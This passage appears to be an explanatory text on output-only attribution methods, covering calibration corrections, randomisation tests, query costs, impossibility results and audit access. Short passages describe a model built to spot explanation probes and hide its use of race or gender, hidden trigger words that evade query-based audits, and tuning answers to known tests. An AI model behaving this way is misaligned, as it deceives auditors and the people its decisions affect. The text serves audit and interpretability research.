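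This result partly makes sense, because a logit of −1 is unusually high for a scan with a missing patch, so the rest of the scan still indicates a tumour. But the original model changes its prediction to "healthy" without the patch, and the corrected map hardly shows this. If the tumour and healthy scans had identical logits after removal, no function of the logits could tell them apart, and MCal's best estimate would be the share of those scans that the model had classified as tumours when they were intact. If that share were 50%, the patch would score 0.48.

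The two targets differ where the model makes mistakes. For example, a model might predict a tumour in every scan from one hospital because of a marker in the corner, and be right half the time. Correcting towards the true labels moves the predicted probability for these scans towards 50%, to the extent that the correction can distinguish them from other scans. Correcting towards MCal's target reinforces the mistake, which is useful to an auditor looking for the model's faults but not to a doctor who wants to know how likely a tumour is.

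MCal's corrected probability is best read as the chance that the model would predict the class if it saw the whole input. On intact inputs (removal level 0), that chance is always 100% for the predicted class. Scaling up the logits therefore always lowers the loss, and only a penalty or a limit on the number of training steps prevents extreme confidence. An MCal correction fitted at this level can cause the saturation that ReCalX is meant to fix.

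### Which model does the map explain?

Decker and colleagues consider ReCalX faithful to the original model because it preserves the information in the outputs and the order of the classes. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. They expect users to deploy the corrected version, whose accuracy in their experiments was comparable or better at every removal level.

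Preserving information is not enough. Swapping the outputs of two classes preserves all the information because the swap can be reversed, but an explanation of one class would then describe the other. Keeping the classes in the same order rules this out, but decisions can still change. Suppose a bank approves loans when the model's probability of repayment is at least 90%. A temperature of 2 lowers 95% to 81%, so the bank would reject an application it would otherwise have approved, unless it also lowered the threshold.

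The corrected model is the right one to explain if the bank uses the corrected probabilities. If the bank uses the raw outputs, a corrected map explains a model that the bank doesn't use to make decisions. Correction is still reasonable when the reader wants to know how much each feature supports a class and the raw model's responses to black patches are irrelevant because such patches never appear in its inputs in practice.

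This no longer holds if data are sometimes missing when the model is in use. A bank may replace a blank income field with the average income, exactly as the explanation method does. If this changes the prediction unreasonably, the fault affects customers, and correcting the outputs only for the explanation would hide it.

Those who control the model can also change it. Jain and colleagues show that transformer architectures can represent missing parts of an image more naturally, which avoids much of the problem. This gives the explanation method better outputs, but the changed model must also be the one in use, because its explanations may not apply to the original.

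### Correction and the randomisation tests

Scafarto and colleagues suggest that a good explanation method should react to calibration, and that a new sanity check could test for this. This is too strict as a general rule. When a method explains the logits, changing a single temperature only rescales the scores. With two classes, it can't change the order of the occlusion scores even when the method explains the probabilities. A check that compares normalised maps or ranks would therefore fail methods that work correctly.

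Correction also changes what the existing tests measure. If a network's outputs contain no information about the true class, each class is as common among inputs with the same output as it is in the whole dataset. If the network is calibrated, it must return those frequencies for every input, so occlusion, LIME and Shapley scores are all 0.

Networks with random weights, or trained on shuffled labels, come close to this on new pictures. They don't reliably give the correct class a higher logit, so fitting a temperature to the true labels usually gives a very high value. The example below applies a temperature of 100 to the random toy model from the weight test. The scaled rows show the scores divided by the largest absolute score.

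| Random model, occlusion scores | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| Temperature 100 | −0.001 | 0.003 | −0.005 |
| Uncorrected, scaled | −0.21 | 0.27 | −1 |
| Temperature 100, scaled | −0.25 | 0.50 | −1 |

The correction makes the random model's scores roughly 50 to 90 times smaller, but after scaling the map looks as vivid as before. The order of the scores hasn't changed, so their signed rank correlation with the trained model's scores is still 0.5. A weight test based on similarity alone would therefore miss the drop in size, which is the most important effect of the correction. The absolute scores add up to 0.35 for the trained model and to less than 0.01 for the corrected random one, so on the same colour scale the random model's map would be almost blank.

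A blank map doesn't show that the explanation method works well, because the temperature makes it blank. Correcting the outputs can also hide what the network relies on. If a network memorised shuffled labels by reading serial numbers, the uncorrected map would highlight them, but the corrected map would be nearly blank because serial numbers are unrelated to the true classes. That map would correctly show a doctor that the network found little evidence of the true class, but it would mislead a programmer trying to find out what the network uses.

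The outcome also depends on the type of correction:

- **A temperature reused from the trained network** has no reason to make the random network's scores small. The tester has to fit a new one for each network.
- **A temperature fitted to unequal classes** may not remove the scores. It can only pull the probabilities towards equal values, and if the random network happens to favour the commonest class, the best temperature may be quite low.
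- **An affine map fitted to true labels**, as in Dirichlet calibration, is a small classifier in its own right. The logits of a random network can still differ systematically between classes, and the map can learn to use those differences. The random network then becomes partly trained, which defeats the purpose of the weight test.
- **MCal** learns from the random network's own predictions, so its scores don't have to vanish. They do vanish if the random network predicts the same class for every input.

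If the network has memorised shuffled labels, the tester also has to calibrate it on held-out pictures. The network reproduces the shuffled labels on its training pictures, so calibrating against those labels would leave its predictions confident.

These effects follow from the formulas but still need to be tested experimentally. Scafarto and colleagues did not run either randomisation test on their corrected networks, and the main experiments on ReCalX and MCal measure calibration, bias, retraining loss and robustness instead. A direct test would compute maps for the trained and randomised networks, before and after correction, and report the maps' similarity and the size of their scores.

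### Choosing and checking a correction

1. Decide which outputs the explanation is about. If raw outputs drive the decisions, explain those and treat a corrected map as additional information.

2. Check for overconfidence and missingness bias with the experiment on labelled inputs from the previous section. Leave the outputs alone if they are already accurate enough.

3. Choose the simplest correction that fits the fault. One temperature is enough if the same value works at every removal level. If the best value varies, use ReCalX. If predictions shift towards certain classes, try another baseline value, then an affine map. Fit the map to true labels if the probabilities should describe the world, or to the model's own predictions if they should describe the model.

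4. Check the correction on examples that played no part in fitting it. Look at every removal level, including intact inputs, and at separate regions of the image, whose errors can cancel in the average.

5. Explain the same inputs before and after correction with the same masks. Compare the order of the features and the unscaled scores, and look for new scores on features that the model ignores. If a deletion test is part of the comparison, run both maps on the same version of the model.

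6. Repeat the explanation with all temperatures doubled. An improvement that continues to grow doesn't depend on good calibration.

7. Run the weight test on the uncorrected outputs to judge the explanation method. Then fit the correction again for the random network and draw its map on the trained network's colour scale, to see how much the whole procedure attributes to a model that has learned nothing.

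8. Publish the correction, its target and the temperatures with the map, and include the uncorrected map if the two rank the main features differently.

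## When to use a method that sees only outputs

Someone who can only query a model has to use an output-only method. For those who also have the weights, the best method depends mostly on their question and how many queries they can run.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that treating the model as a black box lets developers choose any model, any type of explanation and any way of describing the input. For example, an explanation of a text classifier can refer to words even if the model calculates with long lists of numbers. A team that replaces a neural network with a decision forest, which has no useful gradients, can keep its explanation procedure and compare the two models directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) suggests fitting several kinds of model and checking whether their explanations agree.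 Agreement is weaker evidence if all the explanations rely on the same unrealistic replacement values.

### Counting the queries

Occlusion takes d + 1 queries for d features. RISE takes one query per mask, and LIME and Kernel SHAP take one per sampled set of features. Estimating Shapley values by restoring the features in m random orders takes m(d − 1) + 2 queries, because all orders share the queries for the empty and complete inputs.

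Suppose a tester wants to explain 200 images, each divided into 49 patches, and the service answers 20 queries per second.

| Method | Queries per image | Time for 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 50 | 8 minutes |
| RISE, 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP, 1,000 sets | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 962 | 2.7 hours |
| Exact Shapley values | 563 trillion | 178 million years |

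The Kernel SHAP figure assumes one fixed replacement value. If the method instead fills gaps with values drawn from the data, each set needs one query per draw. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 sets and 100 draws for tabular data, or up to 50,000 model evaluations per explanation. For integrated gradients it used only 20 steps, and a plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. Anyone who has the weights and thousands of inputs to explain therefore has a strong reason to consider gradients.

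Running time depends on more than the number of queries. In the Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues ran LIME with up to 3,000 samples per map. The slowest settings took 3.9 seconds with the SLIC segmentation algorithm, 12.5 seconds with Quickshift and 33.6 seconds with Felzenszwalb, largely because the algorithms produced different numbers of segments.

A developer looking for faults also has to decide how many predictions to explain. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) planted a fault in a classifier of film reviews by removing every negative training example that contained the word "movie". On test sentences with that word, accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word. Even at 3.3%, 30 randomly chosen explanations would have only a 63% chance of including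 one such sentence, and a 95% chance would take about 90 explanations. At 1,000 queries per explanation, that is 90,000 queries, even if the method is perfect and explaining one such sentence is enough to reveal the fault. Choosing sentences on which the model makes unexpected mistakes takes fewer queries than choosing at random.

### Sampling noise and settings

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) lists sampling variability among the main disadvantages of output-only methods. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) reports that when Shapley values are estimated from m random orders, their variance falls in proportion to 1/m. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many queries.

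The toy classifier from the beginning, with the logit −1 + 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0x₃, shows how much the number of sampled orders matters. Its exact Shapley values are 0.43 for x₁ and 0.28 for x₂. An order that restores x₁ before x₂ favours x₁ by 0.51, and one that restores x₂ before x₁ favours x₂ by 0.21. As a result, x₂ wrongly comes out ahead 19% of the time with five random orders and 2% of the time with 20. Following each order with its reverse removes the error here, because x₁ and x₂ then precede each other equally often. With more features, it usually reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

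LIME's kernel width, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance from the original input, has a less obvious effect on noise. A narrow kernel makes the explanation more local but leaves fewer samples that count. The effective number of samples is

(the sum of the weights)² / (the sum of the squared weights)

Suppose LIME removes each of 49 patches with a probability of 50%, and a sample's weight halves with each patch removed. On average, 1,000 samples carry about as much information as 6 equally weighted ones, far too few to estimate 49 scores. A tester who wants a narrow kernel should remove fewer patches per sample instead of drawing many distant samples that get almost no weight.

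The choice of segmentation can strongly affect LIME's scores. In Huber and colleagues' insertion test on Frostbite with black replacement, LIME's average score for the q-value was 2.71 with Felzenszwalb, 3.25 with SLIC and 5.12 with Quickshift, compared with 0.51 for random maps. Segmentation may not explain the whole difference, since they also tuned the number of samples separately for each version. The tuning results also show signs of noise. With one fixed Quickshift segmentation, the combined score on ten game states was 4.23 for 1,500 samples, 4.80 for 2,500 and 4.50 for 3,000. More samples should not make an explanation worse, so the drop between 2,500 and 3,000 is probably due to chance. Repeated runs would settle this, but Huber and colleagues don't report any.

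Occlusion has no sampling noise, but it still depends on the baseline value. The Atari results, for example, reversed between black and grey patches. Methods that use a model's internals can share this weakness. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum.

### Equal outputs, different mechanisms

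An output-only explanation method can't distinguish two models that give the same outputs on the inputs it queries. For example, a second model could agree with the toy classifier except when both x₁ and x₂ are missing, where it returns 0.95 instead of 0.27. Occlusion never removes both features at once, so it gives the two models the same scores.

| | Occlusion, x₁ and x₂ | Shapley values, x₁ and x₂ |
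|---|---|---|
| Toy classifier | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.28 |
| Second model | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.09, −0.06 |

More queries would expose this difference, but not the difference between a network that computes the toy formula and one that looks up the eight answers in a table. That second difference hardly matters to the person affected by the decision, because both networks would give them the same decision however their data changed. It matters to a developer who plans to retrain the model, since further training may change the two networks differently.

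Because these methods rely on queries, a developer can also deceive their users by building a model that detects the artificial inputs LIME or SHAP creates. The model returns harmless outputs for those inputs but still uses race or gender for real applicants. Realistic test cases, such as pairs of complete applications that differ only in the protected characteristic, are harder to distinguish from real applications.

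### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attributions to work out how a model's output would change if one feature changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this use, and their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

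Suppose a bank's model uses only income. It gives an applicant earning €50,000 an approval probability of 0.6, and the baseline income of €20,000 gives 0.2. Completeness requires attributions to sum to the difference between these two outputs, so income's attribution must be 0.4. It would be 0.4 whether the probability at €55,000 were 0.7 or 0.5, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether earning more would help. Querying the model once more, at €55,000, would show whether that raise would help.

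The theorem generalises this example. Choose an input, a feature, a small range around the feature's value and any two ways in which the output might vary within that range, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attributions and has to decide which behaviour the model has. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second behaviour, and specificity is the probability of recognising the first, each taken for the model for which it is lowest. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the attributions guarantees better results than guessing.

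The theorem applies only when the baseline includes values outside the chosen range and the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover features with only a few possible values, like the on–off features of the toy classifier.

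Among the output-only methods, the theorem applies to Shapley values. Occlusion, RISE and LIME are not complete in general, so the theorem gives no evidence for or against them. It also does not rule out using Shapley values to divide the output among the features.

Requiring a guarantee for the least favourable model is strict, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested typical models, training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the attributions showed the direction in which a feature changed the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

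For questions about small changes to the input, the choice of comparison mattered more in these experiments than access to the model's internals. LIME succeeded using only outputs, and its small random changes around the input matched the question, whereas integrated gradients used the network's gradients but compared the input with a distant baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the changes of interest directly. They give a formula for detecting whether a feature matters, when the output can't change faster than a known rate L. If the feature can move by δ and the smallest effect of interest is ε, then n random queries detect the effect with a probability of

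1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a change of 5% in the feature and an effect of 1%, five queries give a probability of 92%. Reaching a probability over 90% for ten features that may act together takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct querying therefore suits narrow questions, and it requires a known limit on how fast the output changes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to gradient methods too. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features), because equally good models can rely on different features. For the two logistic regression classifiers with identical first and second columns, a faithful ranking puts the first column ahead for one classifier and the second ahead for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both must misrepresent one of them or leave the pair unordered.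 This limit matters less for explaining one fixed model than for learning about the data from a model that might have turned out differently.

### Pitfalls and their conditions

Molnar and colleagues review mistakes in using model-agnostic methods. They focus on global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour, but many of the mistakes also affect explanations of single predictions.

| Pitfall | When it causes trouble | Remedy |
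|---|---|---|
| Using one method for every purpose | The method answers a different question | State the question before the analysis |
| Explaining a model that generalises badly | The reader wants to learn about the world | Measure accuracy on unseen data |
| Using a needlessly complex model | A simple model predicts about as well | Start with a linear model or a small tree |
| Ignoring dependent features | Replacements create unrealistic inputs | Check for dependence, including non-linear dependence, and group features |
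| Misreading conditional methods | Replacements are consistent with the remaining features | Explain that a feature the model ignores can receive a score |
| Ignoring interactions | One feature's effect depends on another | Plot individual cases or measure interactions |
| Ignoring uncertainty | The method samples, or the training set is small | Repeat the explanation and retrain the model |
| Using too many features | Costs grow and chance findings accumulate | Group features and correct significance tests |
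| Reading scores as causes | The reader wants to intervene | Justify causal assumptions separately |

Molnar and colleagues illustrate a mismatch between method and question with a model trained to predict a random number from 20 unrelated random features. SHAP showed that the model relied on many of the features. Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy on new data drops when a feature is shuffled, showed that none was useful. Both results were correct, but a developer checking what the model uses needs SHAP, while a scientist looking for useful predictors needs permutation importance.

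Interactions between features can hide an effect when it is averaged. In another of their simulations, raising x₂ lowers the outcome by 6 per unit when x₃ is negative and raises it by 6 otherwise, so the average effect is close to zero. Testing many features can instead suggest effects that don't exist. With 50 irrelevant features and independent tests at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is 92%.

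Several of these pitfalls arise even with access to a model's internals. If a model generalises badly, a gradient map is no better a guide to the world than an occlusion map. But unrealistic inputs and sampling noise come from the way most output-only methods work, and a plain gradient avoids both.

### Internal access and faithfulness

Reading a model's internals does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Guided Backpropagation uses the model's weights directly, yet its maps barely changed when researchers randomized those weights. Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights, which many language models use to set how strongly each word influences the processing of the others, provide faithful explanations.

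*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights didn't correlate consistently with gradients or with the effects of removing words, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input, which doesn't produce a complete working model. When they trained one alternative model for a whole dataset, its weights stayed closer to the originals. They concluded that attention isn't the one true explanation, but that the earlier experiments hadn't ruled it out as an explanation.

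Chaszczewicz argues that research on explanations follows a pattern, citing this dispute and the histories of saliency maps and of explanations for networks that process graphs. Researchers introduce a method using simple demonstrations, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests contradict one another. For graph networks, which method ranked first in a study depended on the dataset, the network and the measure. Two studies of credit-card fraud used the same group of experts, but only one found that explanations improved the results.

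She concludes that users should treat an explanation method as a black box itself unless there is evidence that it works for the task at hand. Her three case histories can't establish how often the pattern occurs, and she discusses LIME and SHAP only briefly. But her conclusion fits the results of Bilodeau and colleagues, where the same LIME procedure worked for some tabular tasks and failed on images. The conclusion applies at least as much to internal methods, which make up most of her examples.

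A method that sees only outputs should be tested on the task it will be used for. For debugging, Idahl and colleagues recommend planting a known fault in the training data and checking that the model has learned it, by comparing the model's accuracy on the altered and original data. A developer can then see whether the explanation reveals the fault. They advise choosing a fault that could occur naturally, because an obvious one, such as an odd word inserted into every sentence, can be spotted without any explanation.

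### How much access auditors need

For someone who doesn't own the model, the choice of method depends on access policy. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, white-box access includes weights and gradients, and outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They count sampling probabilities as grey-box information, so an auditor who receives only text or labels lacks information that most of the explanation methods described here require.

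Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who rely on queries easily miss rare failures, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A hidden trigger made of three particular words from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one of a trillion combinations, and random queries will practically never hit it. Auditors also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. Their results depend on the inputs they choose, and a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, study internal mechanisms and retrain the model to look for dormant abilities.

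Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least query access. Queries provide evidence of what the system actually does, which source code or documentation may leave uncertain. Query tests also need fewer resources, expose no trade secrets and still work after the developer changes the model. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption and the significance level sets the rate of false accusations.

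For example, an auditor might submit 400 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Suppose the decision differs in 40 pairs, and the woman is the one rejected in 30 of them. If neither sex were at a disadvantage, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.2%. This is strong evidence of discrimination, and the auditor can get it without the weights or a saliency map. However, the auditor's queries must reach the same system that customers use.

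Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough. Queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, and legal remedies may require more information. So their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mainly about how much access should be normal. Query access is enough to establish many facts about decisions, but Casper and colleagues have the better argument when an auditor must rule out behaviour that appears only under unknown conditions. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise that weakens the objection about trade secrets. Auditors could run any analysis on the model, including gradient methods, through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying its weights.

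### Language models behind an interface

Many language models are available only through a paid interface. Sridhar and colleagues cite such services as an example of complete black boxes, whose users cannot retrain the model or change its architecture. For these users, removing words or passages from the prompt is the natural way to find out what influenced an answer.

The procedure is the same as for images. Sridhar and colleagues treated every word as a feature in their tests on medical exam questions and replaced removed words with the placeholder "UNKWORDS". For long prompts, whole sentences or passages make better features because they keep the text grammatical and reduce the number of queries. With ten passages, occlusion takes 11 queries and exact Shapley values take 1,024. Two passages that state the same fact can both score near 0 under occlusion, so pairs are worth removing too.

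If the interface returns the probability of each possible answer, every output-only method works as before. Some interfaces list only the most likely next words, so the tester knows only an upper limit on the probability of an answer missing from the list. Others return only text, without probabilities.

When answers vary from run to run, a tester can submit each prompt many times and use the frequency of an answer as its estimated probability. With r repetitions, the standard error is

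√(p(1 − p) / r)

Occlusion takes 1,100 queries for ten passages with 100 repetitions per prompt. If the probabilities are near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 0.07, so an effect of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 1,250 repetitions per prompt, or 13,750 queries.

If the service always returns the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt adds no information. The output is 1 if the answer stays the same when features are removed and 0 if it changes, which is the extreme form of saturation. Occlusion gives a score of 0 to every feature whose removal alone doesn't change the answer. Methods that remove several features at once still work, because they measure how often the answer stays the same, but they can give two features the same score when one has a stronger effect.

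Open-ended answers are also hard to compare, because two texts can express the same conclusion in different words. The tester must either sort the answers into categories or measure their similarity to the original, and the attribution then depends on that choice as well as on the model. It may also depend on a safety filter. If deleting a word stops the filter from blocking an answer, the word gets a high score even if the model's own answer doesn't change.

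The two calibration remedies, ReCalX and MCal, also cannot be used with text-only interfaces, because both need logits or a full list of probabilities. With only a label to work from, any correction must treat all queries with the same label identically, however confident the model was.

If a service doesn't return probabilities, the tester can partly replace them by repeating each query and counting how often each answer appears. The service itself can apply the temperature scaling if the tester can set its sampling temperature and each answer is a single token (the unit of text a model produces in one step). But the tester still has to find the right temperature, and repeating each of ReCalX's 20,000 queries 100 times would take two million queries. It is usually more realistic to leave the outputs uncorrected and check for missingness bias by counting the predicted classes. It also helps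 to submit the unchanged prompt at the start and end of the session, because the owner may replace the model in between.

### Choosing a method

Each budget in the table covers one explanation. For any method, the tester should record the baseline value and the date of the queries.

| Access | Purpose | Queries | Method | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or labels | Find the passages behind an answer | About 1,000 | Remove passages singly and in pairs, with repetitions if answers vary | Repeat the unchanged prompt, try another placeholder, count answers at each removal level |
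| Probabilities | Learn what happens if one feature is missing | d + 1 | Occlusion | Try another baseline value, compare probability and logit maps, measure calibration |
| Probabilities, up to about 11 features | Divide the output among the features | Up to 2,048 | Exact Shapley values | Look for dependent features, measure calibration at every removal level |
| Probabilities, many features | Divide the output among the features | 1,000 or more | Shapley values from paired random orders, or Kernel SHAP | Repeat with new samples, group dependent features, measure calibration |
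| Any | Advise someone on how to change a decision | A few per proposed change | Query the proposed changes directly | Use realistic values, test the changes together |
| Any that returns decisions | Audit for unequal treatment | Hundreds of matched pairs in total | Hypothesis test on the decisions | Fix the threshold beforehand, confirm that customers use the same system |
| Weights | Debug a model on many inputs | One gradient per input, then d + 1 for selected cases | Gradients first, then occlusion | Weight randomisation test, planted fault |
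| Weights or a controlled interface to them | Search for hidden triggers or dormant abilities | Depends on the search | Gradient-based attacks, retraining and study of internal mechanisms | Report the access granted, test on a model with a planted trigger |
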